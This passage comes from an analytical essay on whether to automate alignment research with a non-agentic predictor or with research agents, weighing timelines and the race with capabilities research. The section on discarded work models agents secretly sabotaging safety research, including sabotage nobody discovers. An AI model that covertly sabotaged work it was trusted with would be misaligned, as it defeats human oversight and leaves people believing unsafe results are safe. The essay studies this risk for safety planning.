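These forecasts leave a substantial chance of a longer window. Christiano's figure implies a two-in-three chance that it will take more than a year. The forecasts also aren't independent, since Cotra and the AI Futures Project both rely on METR's assessment. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A month earlier, Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration, which suggests a longer window.

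Agents may also lack some of the abilities they need to take over research. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors reviewed its work as they would a conference submission and rejected both attempts. The agent could do the engineering, but it committed too early to a few approaches and struggled to abandon bad ones. Original research may therefore delay automation more than coding does, though newer models have come out since.

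If only one year is left, the 500 researchers can complete 1,100 researcher-years of work with a predictor or 2,500 with agents. Completing 10,000 researcher-years in that year would require a speed-up of 20. LawZero plans to show its first products in 2027, so its predictor might arrive too late to help. On the shortest forecasts, researchers could use only ordinary language models as predictors.

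### The race with capabilities research

The main argument for speed is Carlsmith's account of a race between feedback loops. He doubts that developers could agree on anything like a sustained global pause, so safety research has to keep up with capabilities research. Safety researchers using a predictor would still have to wait for people to run every experiment.

Suppose dangerous capabilities are six years away at the old pace of progress. If progress is twice as fast, they are three years away, as in the example. But if progress is twice as fast in the first year and four times as fast in the second, they are two years away, and the researchers with the predictor complete 2,200 researcher-years of work instead of 3,300. If the agents' help with alignment also doubles in the second year, from 5 times to 10, the researchers with agents still complete 7,500 researcher-years.

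The agents keep up because what matters is the ratio between the two kinds of research. If *N* researchers work *s* times as fast as before, capabilities research goes *c* times as fast, and dangerous capabilities are *D* years away at the old pace, the window lasts *D*/*c* years and

alignment work done = *N* × *D* × *s*/*c*.

If agents make both kinds of research five times as fast, the 500 researchers have 1.2 years and complete 3,000 researcher-years of work. They would have completed the same amount in six years without AI.

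So the result depends on who gives up the agents. If a single safety team switches to a predictor, it loses more than half its output, and capabilities research continues as before. If every developer gave up research agents, the window would go back to six years, and the researchers with the predictor would complete 6,600 researcher-years of work. They would complete less with agents if the agents made capabilities research more than 2.3 times as fast, which is within METR's range. This assumes that the predictor doesn't also speed up capabilities research.

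Nobody has published a measurement of *s* and *c* for the same organisation at the same time. The technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's later assessment that AI alone has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They note that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Safety research may already be falling behind, but the two figures cover different people and different months.

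There are reasons to expect a gap. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that AI companies automate capabilities research by giving AI more and more tasks that are easy to score. Benchmarks for capabilities research already exist, and some data companies sell tasks for it, so frmsaul calls for many more safety benchmarks. Some safety questions are hard to score this way, such as whether a technique will keep working for smarter models.

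Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capabilities research also includes work that is hard to evaluate. This should slow the automation of capabilities research too, and it gives developers a commercial reason to find better ways to evaluate such work. But he warns that they may find them only after capabilities research has taken off, when alignment researchers have lost much of the time they needed.

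### Would a predictor favour safety research?

A predictor could improve the ratio if it helped safety research more than capabilities research. One reason to expect this is that the difficulty of checking results probably slows alignment research more, and a trustworthy second opinion would help with checking. Another is that some alignment failures may appear only in long, expensive runs, which are the most useful to forecast.

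But most of the evidence so far comes from capabilities research. The forecasts that cut an agent's time from 24 hours to about 15 were for ordinary machine-learning tasks, and the forecasts that improved with records of past experiments were about training and running language models. Such research produces thousands of scored results that a predictor can learn from, far more than alignment research does. Frontier models are also not naturally good at forecasting alignment failures. And capabilities researchers run the largest experiments, so they could save the most by skipping some.

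On this evidence, an ordinary predictor is at least as likely to favour capabilities research as alignment research. Its owner could change that by giving safety teams access first. The guardrail might also refuse questions whose answers would speed up dangerous capabilities, if somebody defined that as a harm. But either kind of researcher could ask how to make training more stable, and nobody has tested whether a guardrail could tell them apart.

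### Work that has to be thrown away

The reason to accept less speed is that the faster results may turn out to be unusable. If people discard a fifth of the agents' work, the speed-up falls from 5 to 4. If they discard 56%, it falls to 2.2 and the agents are no faster than the predictor. This assumes that none of the work done with the predictor is discarded and that people notice each failure soon after it happens.

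Failures might instead come all at once, because many agents can share the same model. Suppose a job needs 5,000 researcher-years, which takes two years with agents and about four and a half with the predictor. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that the researchers discover at the end that the agents have been sabotaging the work. They would then have to start again with the predictor, and the job would take six and a half years in total.

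If only three years are available, the agents have a 70% chance of success and the predictor has none. With five years, the predictor is certain to succeed and the agents still have a 70% chance. The researchers could raise that to 91% by starting again with different agents, provided those have an independent 30% chance of failing. So the risk of large failures is a reason to choose the slower predictor only when there is enough time to use it.

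Sabotage that nobody discovers is worse, because nobody knows to make a second attempt. In the example where the amount of work was unknown, using the agents raised the chance of success from 51% to 63%. That advantage disappears if using them adds a 19% chance that the finished result is unsafe but everyone believes it is safe.

Bengio and colleagues have this kind of failure in mind when they argue that an untrusted agent should not advise people on how to build safe agents.

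Carlsmith's account of how people evaluate research helps explain why trust also affects speed. People can judge research by examining it or by considering the process that produced it. With a human colleague, they usually have good evidence that the person was trying to do honest work. They have less evidence of this with an AI agent, so they have to examine its work more closely, which takes time. A predictor trained as LawZero proposes would give them some evidence about the process, but that evidence would be only as good as the untested assumptions behind the argument that the predictor is safe.

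Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research. He would begin with empirical research, where experiments can expose many mistakes, and use the results to build better ways of evaluating the rest. This plan accepts some risk from agents to save time, and how much risk is reasonable depends on how much time would otherwise be available.

### What could lengthen the window

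Developers or governments could make more time by slowing capabilities research. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing frontier development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

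The AI Futures Project wants to go much further and delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). With about 14 years available, the 500 researchers in the example would need to work only 1.4 times as fast to complete 10,000 researcher-years, so a predictor would easily be fast enough.

So far, companies have slowed down by much less. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks very substantial, because the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to twelve months.

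But a six-week delay to one training run doesn't add six weeks to the window, because the rest of the company's research continues. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Three days would give the 500 researchers about nine more researcher-years of work with the predictor, or about twenty with agents. The delay could still be valuable to Anthropic if it makes the next model safer. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

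Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that applying this wait to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it were kept up throughout the period of rapid progress.

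A waiting period could improve the ratio as well as lengthen the window. Amodei's version of the rule covers only the use of a new model to enhance capabilities, so safety researchers could start using the model immediately. Most of that benefit goes to people who work with agents.

How long the US could safely wait is disputed. Lifland believes that the many years needed far exceed the country's lead over China, so a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the US advantage in computing power matters more than this lead. The US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and this advantage becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research.

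Developers can also move resources to safety without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects focused on alignment. In the example, going from 500 to 600 researchers would reduce the speed-up needed in a three-year window from 6.7 times to 5.6 times.

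Companies can also shift computing power to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving some from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. This doesn't delay capabilities, and the best tested rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how much a given amount of computing power spent on safety research lowers risk, which is as uncertain as the amount of work in the simpler model.

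### Does work done now matter?

The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* examines the claim that alignment work done now matters little because most of the useful work will happen at "crunch time", when AI is much better at research. If AI will soon do most alignment research, today's choice between predictors and agents might seem unimportant too.

The claim assumes an additive model, in which the total work needed is the sum of human work and AI work. If 500 researchers work without AI this year, and AI makes them ten times as productive next year, they complete 500 researcher-years of work this year and the equivalent of 5,000 next year. This year's work is only about 9% of the two-year total.

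In the post's alternative, multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge research done by AI, and their understanding limits how much they can get from it. Suppose this year's research makes the same people 20% better at directing and judging, so that next year they complete 6,000 researcher-years of work instead of 5,000. The extra 1,000 is twice the 500 they produced directly this year.

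A predictor looks better in the multiplicative model, because its user still builds experiments, reads the results and learns from both. One commenter on the post finds language models useful only for questions the commenter can almost answer already, since otherwise they can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one. But someone who works with agents may see the results of many more experiments and learn how to supervise agents, which people don't learn from using a predictor. No study has compared how well predictor users and agent users would later direct AI research.

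Another commenter doubts that people's skill as supervisors will limit research for long. They think the bigger obstacle will be that developers can't safely use their strongest models, so researchers should now work on monitoring and other forms of oversight. The post's author replied that nobody can scientifically measure the chance of a catastrophe, so it is hard to say when better oversight has made a stronger model safe enough to use. The commenter answered that a safety team can at least judge whether it is equally worried about two plans.

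The same commenter would also work now on problems that will be hard for AI to speed up, such as very conceptual research and policy, and on problems that AI could speed up after a few years of preparatory work. The choice between predictors and agents matters least for the conceptual problems. Turning a vague safety question into one with a reliable test would help later agents a great deal, and people can start on that today with either kind of AI.
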